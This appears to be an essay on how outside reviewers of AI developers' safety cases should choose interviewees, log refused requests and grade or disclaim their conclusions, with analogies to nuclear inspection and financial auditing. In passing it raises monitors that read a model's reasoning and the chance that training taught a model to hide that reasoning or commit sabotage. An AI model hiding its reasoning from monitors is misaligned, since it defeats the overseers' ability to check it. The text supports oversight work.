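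These results are compatible if surprise matters mainly for things that the host can change quickly. Miners can rehang a ventilation curtain in minutes, but even a few weeks' warning may not be enough for a hospital to write a missing policy and train its staff to follow it. The Danish hospitals had also agreed to take part, so even those without a date knew that surveyors might come. Hospitals that expect a helpful accreditation visit also have less reason to hide problems than a mine whose inspector can stop production.

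An AI developer's training records are more like the hospital's policies. The company can't convincingly rewrite six months of code history overnight, so a reviewer loses little by asking for it in advance. Conversations are more like the ventilation curtain, because three engineers can agree over lunch how to describe some discarded test results. The Danish trial provides little evidence about this, since its surveyors scored compliance and didn't test whether staff spoke freely. A reviewer should therefore save short notice for meetings and interviews, and give the developer plenty of time to find documents.

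Short notice can be unfair to employees. If a reviewer stops an engineer in a corridor, the engineer has had no chance to check which subjects are off limits and, after the dismissals at OpenAI, may be afraid of getting it wrong. A notice to all staff before the review begins would solve most of this problem. The reviewer should still let anyone postpone a conversation for a day to get advice, without treating the delay as suspicious.

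### Which methods suit an AI developer

Watching ordinary work would also work well at an AI developer, although there is less to see because engineers mostly sit at screens. The best equivalent of watching a repair is probably sitting in on a regular meeting, such as the one where the evaluations team goes through new results, the handover between on-call engineers, the review after an incident, or the discussion of whether a model is ready for release.

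The reviewer can ask for a list of the week's meetings and decide each morning which to attend. If a developer's safety teams held 40 meetings a week and rehearsed five of them, a reviewer who picked three at random would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing only rehearsed ones. Rehearsing all 40 would take so much time that few companies would try.

After a meeting, the reviewer can ask to speak with one or two attendees for ten minutes. Preferably, one of them is someone who said little, since the presenter has already given an account. The reviewer might ask what the meeting left out, or put the same question about a test to both the engineer who built it and an engineer who uses its scores. Limiting interviews to an approved list would largely prevent this, because most attendees may not be on it.

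Staff may become guarded when a reviewer is present, or move candid discussion to a private chat. A reviewer who attends the same weekly meeting for two months will attract less attention than one who appears once. If meetings get shorter or disappear from the calendar after the reviewer starts attending, the reviewer can ask why, though the reason may be ordinary.

A developer could also adopt the NRC's rule and agree that its staff won't tell one another where the reviewer is going next. This would be hard to enforce because employees can easily message one another. But the developer would lose nothing by agreeing to it, and employees who received a warning would at least know that it broke the company's own rules.

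AI reviewers can't easily copy nuclear reviewers' use of shared standards, because AI developers have hardly any. An OSART team can report a problem only if it can cite a paragraph of the IAEA's safety standards, and INPO assesses plants against criteria that cover 15 areas of performance. A visiting engineer knows roughly how a control room should run, but a reviewer who watches an AI evaluations team drop 20 test runs has no agreed standard for judging whether that is too many.

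The reviewer can partly avoid this problem by using the developer's own documents as the standard. If the safety case says that two people must approve any exception to monitoring, the reviewer can sit with one of the approvers for half an hour and see whether a second person also approves each exception. This tests whether the company keeps its promises, but not whether those promises were strict enough.

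The nuclear industry's pool of peer reviewers would be even harder to reproduce in AI. A utility in Georgia reveals little of value by letting an engineer from Illinois watch a pump repair, and although some US utilities now compete with one another, the NRC report says they still value sharing what they learn about safety. An OpenAI researcher who spent two weeks in Anthropic's evaluation meetings could learn things that are very valuable to OpenAI, and Anthropic would have to trust the researcher not to share or use them. Because there are only a handful of leading developers, visitors would also have a reason to be lenient with a company that might soon review their own.

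Former employees of the developers are a more practical source of expertise, as long as they left long enough ago that the secrets they know are out of date, and they don't hold shares in any of the companies. They would know what an ordinary week in post-training looks like. But the field changes so quickly that someone who left two years ago may no longer recognise the work.

### Are embedded reviewers like bank examiners?

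Anthropic has compared embedded reviewers to bank examiners, the officials who check whether banks are sound and follow the rules. The comparison is a good answer to developers who say outsiders can't work among commercial secrets. For generations, the largest US banks have operated with examiners who spend long periods on site and see confidential information about customers, loans and trading.

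However, a bank doesn't invite its examiners and can't dismiss them. Under US law, the examiner of a national bank may look into all of its affairs and question its officers and agents under oath. If a bank offered only its head of communications, the examiner could insist on somebody else. An embedded reviewer's rights at an AI company come from a contract, which the company can decline to renew. Bank examiners also apply detailed rules, and their agencies can penalise a bank that breaks them.

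Legally, an embedded reviewer is more like an OSART team than a bank examiner. An OSART team comes by invitation and gives advice that the plant can ignore. Such a reviewer can still be useful, since OSART missions have probably improved many plants, and developers may tell an invited guest things they would keep from an official. But a developer that compares its reviewer to a bank examiner claims some of the credibility of a system in which the company under examination doesn't set the terms.

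Even real examiners can fail. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them. The NRC normally limits how many years inspectors can stay at one site because it worries about them growing too close to the plant. An AI reviewer who works beside the same researchers for a year, and might want a job with them afterwards, is under at least as much pressure to be agreeable.

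Developers could make the comparison more accurate without waiting for a law. They could sign a contract that runs for a fixed period they can't cut short, lets the reviewing organisation choose its own staff subject to security checks, requires employees to answer questions on agreed subjects truthfully, and replaces the individual reviewers every year. Reviewers still couldn't question people under oath, but the developer could no longer end the review because it disliked whom they had been talking to.

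## Spotting a skewed set of interviews and reporting it

A developer that has agreed to let the reviewer choose whom to interview can still refuse a request, answer it late or send somebody else. Employees can also decline for their own reasons. The people interviewed may therefore differ a good deal from the people the reviewer picked, and readers of the final report need to know how.

### Warning signs and how to check them

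All the signs below also turn up in honest reviews, so each one needs a check that can tell the explanations apart.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Several people use the same unusual phrase | It is team jargon, or they all read the same document | Search internal messages from before the review. Jargon will be there, but a line written for the reviewer won't |
| The developer replaces interviewees at the last minute | People fall ill or have to deal with an incident | Rebook the original person and see whether they ever become free |
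| One team is never available | The team has a deadline | Offer several dates after the deadline |
| Nobody can name a disagreement about the work | The matter was simple, or the interviewees joined later | Look for arguments in comments on code and drafts, then ask to meet the people who had them |
| Referrals keep leading to the same few people | Those few did most of the work | Compare them with the code history and incident records, and interview somebody in the records whom nobody has named |

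A reviewer can easily read too much into one of these signs. If a busy company sends a substitute to one in ten meetings, a reviewer who books 20 interviews will get three or more substitutes about a third of the time, and six or more about 1% of the time. Two engineers replaced by their managers are more worrying than four replaced by colleagues who do the same job.

A lack of disagreement in interviews is more suspicious at a company where staff are known to disagree. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, published after OpenAI dismissed them, that 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition to pace AI development. Signing a petition about the whole industry doesn't mean an employee objects to a particular test. Still, a reviewer who interviewed 20 people there and heard of no disagreement about safety would probably have met the wrong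 people or failed to win their trust.

A reviewer who has interviewed both people the developer suggested and people drawn at random from the same teams can make a more general check by comparing the two groups. Suppose one of six suggested interviewees has heard of some discarded test runs, but five of six drawn at random have. If the way interviewees were chosen made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about 4% of the time.

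That result would suggest that the developer's list is skewed, but it wouldn't show that anyone skewed it on purpose. The reviewer usually doesn't need to determine whether they did. A conclusion based on the wrong people is equally weak either way, and accusing the developer of bad faith without proof would distract from the findings.

### Keeping a record of requests

Most of these checks depend on a record that the reviewer starts with its first request. For each request, the record should include:

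- the person or role, and the claim they could help check
- who chose them, and whether by random draw, from records or by referral
- the dates of the request and the answer
- the answer, who gave it, and the reason
- any substitute, and who chose the substitute

Reviewers should also record informal requests. A reviewer might mention an engineer to the developer's contact, hear that she is busy, and never make a formal request. If this happens five times, the reviewer could still truthfully report that the developer refused no requests. For the same reason, reviewers should count any request still unanswered at the deadline as not granted.

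Reviewers should record whether the developer or the employee refused. After the dismissals at OpenAI, for example, an engineer who isn't sure what staff may say to outsiders might turn down an interview that management has approved. The developer could then truthfully say that it had not blocked the interview, although its treatment of other staff might be why the engineer declined. If the developer says that an employee would rather not take part, the reviewer should ask to hear this directly from the employee, in a one-line message with no reason required.

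The reviewer should show the developer the entries about formal requests during the review, so that both can correct any mistakes. The reviewer should keep a separate record of employees who came forward on their own, and the developer should not have access to it.

### Twenty requests and seventeen interviews

Suppose a reviewer follows the 20-interview plan described earlier, in which four of the interviews are with the post-training team. The reviewer meets 14 of the 20 people it chose. The record for the other six looks like this:

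| Person requested | How the reviewer chose them | Answer | Working days to answer | Reason given | Who came instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior post-training engineer who wrote a grader | Code history | Developer refused | 6 | Trade secrets | Nobody |
| Junior post-training engineer | Random draw | Developer refused | 6 | Busy with a training run | Nobody |
| Junior post-training engineer | Random draw | Developer refused | 9 | Busy with a training run | Nobody |
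| Junior evaluations engineer | Random draw | Replaced | 4 | Busy | Head of evaluations, sent by the developer |
| Security engineer | On-call rota | Replaced | 2 | On leave | Colleague on the same rota, sent by the developer |
| Employee outside the main teams | Random draw | Replaced | 1 | Employee declined | Next name on the reviewer's reserve list |

The reviewer has therefore held 17 interviews, 15 of them with people it chose. The developer refused requests for three of the four people the reviewer wanted to interview from post-training, and the fourth was a manager. The developer could still say it refused only 15% of requests.

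If three of the 20 requests had been refused at random, all three would have been for post-training staff about once in 285 reviews. So this is unlikely to be a coincidence, but a training run that kept the whole team busy could easily cause it. The reviewer should offer the two junior engineers half an hour each after the run ends. If the developer agrees, that mostly solves the problem, but if it refuses again with a new reason, the run probably wasn't the main obstacle.

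Waiting for the run to end won't resolve the trade secret concerns about interviewing the engineer who wrote the grader. The reviewer could instead propose limiting the interview to whether the grader was shown the model's reasoning, which the engineer can answer without describing how the grader works.

### Which conclusions survive

If the developer still refuses, the reviewer has to check which interviews each conclusion in the draft report depends on.

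| Draft conclusion | Evidence the reviewer has | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's reported catch rate is accurate | Three chosen evaluations staff, and the test files | The conclusion stands |
| Monitors ran on every cluster | One chosen security engineer, one substitute, and the logs | It stands for the clusters and weeks in the logs |
| Training did not teach the model to hide its reasoning | A post-training manager | The reviewer withdraws it |
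| A monitor that reads the reasoning would catch sabotage | Tests of the monitor | It holds only if training did not teach the model to hide its reasoning |
| No employee knows of an unreported incident | All 17 interviews | The reviewer reports that nobody it met mentioned one, and that it met no frontline post-training staff |

The security conclusion holds even if a different employee is interviewed, because the reviewer can check the logs to see whether a monitor was running. There may be no record of what the post-training team noticed but didn't write up. The reviewer might read the grader's code and find that the grader never received the model's reasoning. That would support a narrower conclusion about that grader, but the reviewer still wouldn't know whether somebody on the team had seen the model hide its reasoning and assumed it was a bug.

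The refusals greatly reduce the chance of finding a problem in that team. If five of its 30 members knew of a problem and would mention it, four random interviews would reach at least one of them about 54% of the time, and one random interview would do so about 17% of the time. The only interviewee was a manager picked on purpose, so the actual chance may be below 17%.

Missing interviews can also skew counts of opinions. Suppose the reviewer chose 20 people and met 14 of them, and two of those 14 (14%) distrust an evaluation. If the other six all trusted it, the share of the 20 who distrust it would be 10%. If all six distrusted it, the share would be 40%. The reviewer should publish that range but should not present it as an estimate for the whole workforce, because it chose many of the 20 for what they were likely to know.

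### How financial auditors treat limits imposed by management

Financial auditors have had rules for this situation for decades. An auditor's report contains an opinion on whether a company's accounts are reliable, and International Standard on Auditing 705 covers what to do when the auditor can't give a clean one. If the auditor finds errors in the accounts, the opinion may be qualified (sound except for a stated problem) or adverse (the accounts as a whole are wrong). If the auditor couldn't get enough evidence, they either give a qualified opinion or issue a disclaimer, which means they give no opinion.

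The choice depends on whether the possible effects of the gap are "pervasive". IRBA's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*, the South African regulator's copy of the standard, defines effects as pervasive if they are not confined to specific parts of the accounts, if they are confined to parts that make up a substantial proportion of the accounts, or if they concern disclosures that are fundamental to users' understanding. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026) has the same definition.

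Under the older edition of the standard reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, an auditor who discovers during the work that management has limited access to evidence must ask management to remove the limit before turning to a qualified opinion. If management refuses, the auditor must tell those charged with governance, usually the board, according to Masomo Msingi's *Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*, a student copy of the standard. The auditor also looks for other ways to get the evidence. If the evidence is still missing and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor should withdraw from the audit where that is practicable and legal, and otherwise disclaim an opinion.

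These steps transfer fairly well to a safety review. The reviewer asks the developer to reconsider, appeals to a board committee if it can reach one, and looks for a substitute in code, logs or former employees. It then grades each conclusion:

| Grade | When to use it | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The evidence is sufficient | "We checked this claim and agree" |
| Qualified | The gap affects a limited part of the safety case | "We agree, except for the claims about training, which we could not check" |
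| Disclaimer | The gap could affect most of the safety case | "We could not reach a conclusion" |
| Adverse | The evidence shows that the safety case fails | "We disagree" |

In the example, the grade for the overall conclusion depends on how the developer argued its safety case. If the developer says the model is too weak to do serious harm and treats the monitor as a backup, the gap in post-training affects only the backup, and the reviewer can give a qualified conclusion that the risk is very low. If the developer admits the model is capable enough and relies on monitors that read its reasoning, almost the whole safety case depends on the claim the reviewer couldn't check. The reviewer should then disclaim, even though 17 of the 20 planned interviews took place.

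A qualified conclusion still needs good evidence for everything it doesn't exclude. In ICAEW's *Limitation on the scope of the audit*, the sample wording has auditors state that their evidence is sufficient and appropriate to support the qualified opinion. A safety reviewer who can't honestly write the same should issue a disclaimer instead.

Auditors also have to put the explanation where people will read it. According to the exam-preparation site PastPaperHero, the paragraph on the reasons for a modified opinion comes immediately after the opinion. AI safety reviews don't have a fixed layout yet. METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3, 2026, and described its process in an appendix to each review. In the executive summary of the first review, METR agrees that the risk is very low but not negligible, calls several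 subclaims weak, and says it would be less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. But the summary doesn't mention interviews, so someone who reads only that won't learn whether METR held any.

METR's practice of naming the version it reviewed is worth copying. If a developer rewrites a claim after the interviews, an engineer's confirmation in an interview applies only to the earlier wording.

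The two fields differ most in what happens after a bad opinion. A disclaimer on a company's accounts can alarm its lenders and breach stock exchange rules, so management has a strong reason to give auditors what they need. A developer faces no comparable automatic penalty when a safety reviewer disclaims, and it can release its model anyway. Auditors should also normally turn down a job if they already know that management's limits on their work will force them to disclaim. AI reviewers probably shouldn't follow that rule strictly while there are so few reviews of any kind, provided they can publish the limits.

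### What AI reviewers have promised to disclose

Transluce has made the most specific promise so far. It says it will report what access it requested from OpenAI, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Including approvals would let readers see what share of requests OpenAI declined, which matters because three refusals out of 20 requests mean something very different from three out of four. However, the promise covers access in general, so Transluce could keep it by listing datasets and models and mentioning staff in a single line.

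Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency". It plans two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and whether monitors could detect a model's reasoning about subversion. According to the terms thezvi quotes, each will include the questions Apollo couldn't assess. Auditors do something similar when they disclaim part of an opinion. Apollo has not promised to report how many interviews it requested, although the published terms don't seem to prevent it from doing so.

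Neither promise would necessarily cover an employee who wanted to talk but gave up. Both reviewers could add a sentence on how staff were allowed to approach them, which would help readers judge how much a short list of refusals shows.

The AEF-1 standard, which Transluce will use to describe its pilot, sets minimum operating conditions for evaluators. Transluce doesn't say whether the standard covers access to staff, so readers shouldn't assume that a reviewer who follows AEF-1 chose its own interviewees. Reviewers should publish their interview figures alongside the AEF-1 information, even if the standard doesn't require it.

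### A model paragraph

The reviewer in the example might put the following directly after its overall conclusion, assuming that the safety case relies only partly on readable reasoning:

> We asked to interview 20 people who worked on the model or its safeguards. We chose all of them ourselves from a list that we had checked against records of the work, ten at random and the rest in other ways. We met 14 of them. The developer refused three requests and sent substitutes of its choice for two others. One person declined, and we replaced them with a randomly drawn name. The three people we were refused were all frontline staff in post-training. The developer cited trade secrets and workload, and did not change its answer when we proposed a narrower interview and later dates. We therefore give no conclusion on whether training taught the model to hide its reasoning. Our agreement that the overall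 risk is very low assumes that it did not.

The wording "in other ways" is vague on purpose, so that the developer can't use the report to work out whether anyone volunteered.

The paragraph also doesn't give the number of interviews in each team, because a small number could identify someone. Leaving out only the smallest team's number doesn't help, because readers can subtract the other teams' numbers from the total. Statistical offices often merge groups to solve the same problem in their tables. The reviewer could combine security with safety research, and give the detailed figures only to a board committee that has agreed not to pass them on to management.

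### The objection that disclosure punishes partial access

If journalists report only published interview refusals, a developer that lets in a reviewer but refuses three interviews will look worse than one that never lets anyone in and so has no refusals to publish. Other developers may then decide that it is safer to allow no access.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) draws many of its criticisms from limits that OpenAI and its reviewers had themselves disclosed, including the narrowed scope of METR's work. The magazine would have had much less to quote if the developer had used no outside reviewers.

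The objection is a good reason to describe refusals fairly, but reviewers should still report them. Without the paragraph above, readers would assume that the reviewer had checked the claim about training, and the developer would get credit for a check it had prevented. Other developers would also learn that they could refuse the most awkward interviews without consequence.

To make disclosure fairer, reviewers can publish the number of interview requests granted alongside the number refused, include the developer's reasons for refusing, and say when they find a reason convincing. They can also give the developer a chance to reverse a refusal before publication. If all reviewers used the same format, readers could compare a developer that allowed 14 of 20 interviews with one that allowed none. Reviewers should also publish the roles they asked for, since a reviewer could inflate the number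 of refusals by requesting people it didn't need to interview.

A reviewer who discloses refusals still risks not being invited back. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but it hopes to return in early 2027 for a longer assessment with broader access. The two sides have not settled the details, so Transluce has a reason to describe refusals gently. But it publicly promised, before the work began, to list what OpenAI declined, so leaving out a refusal would now be harder to justify than including it.
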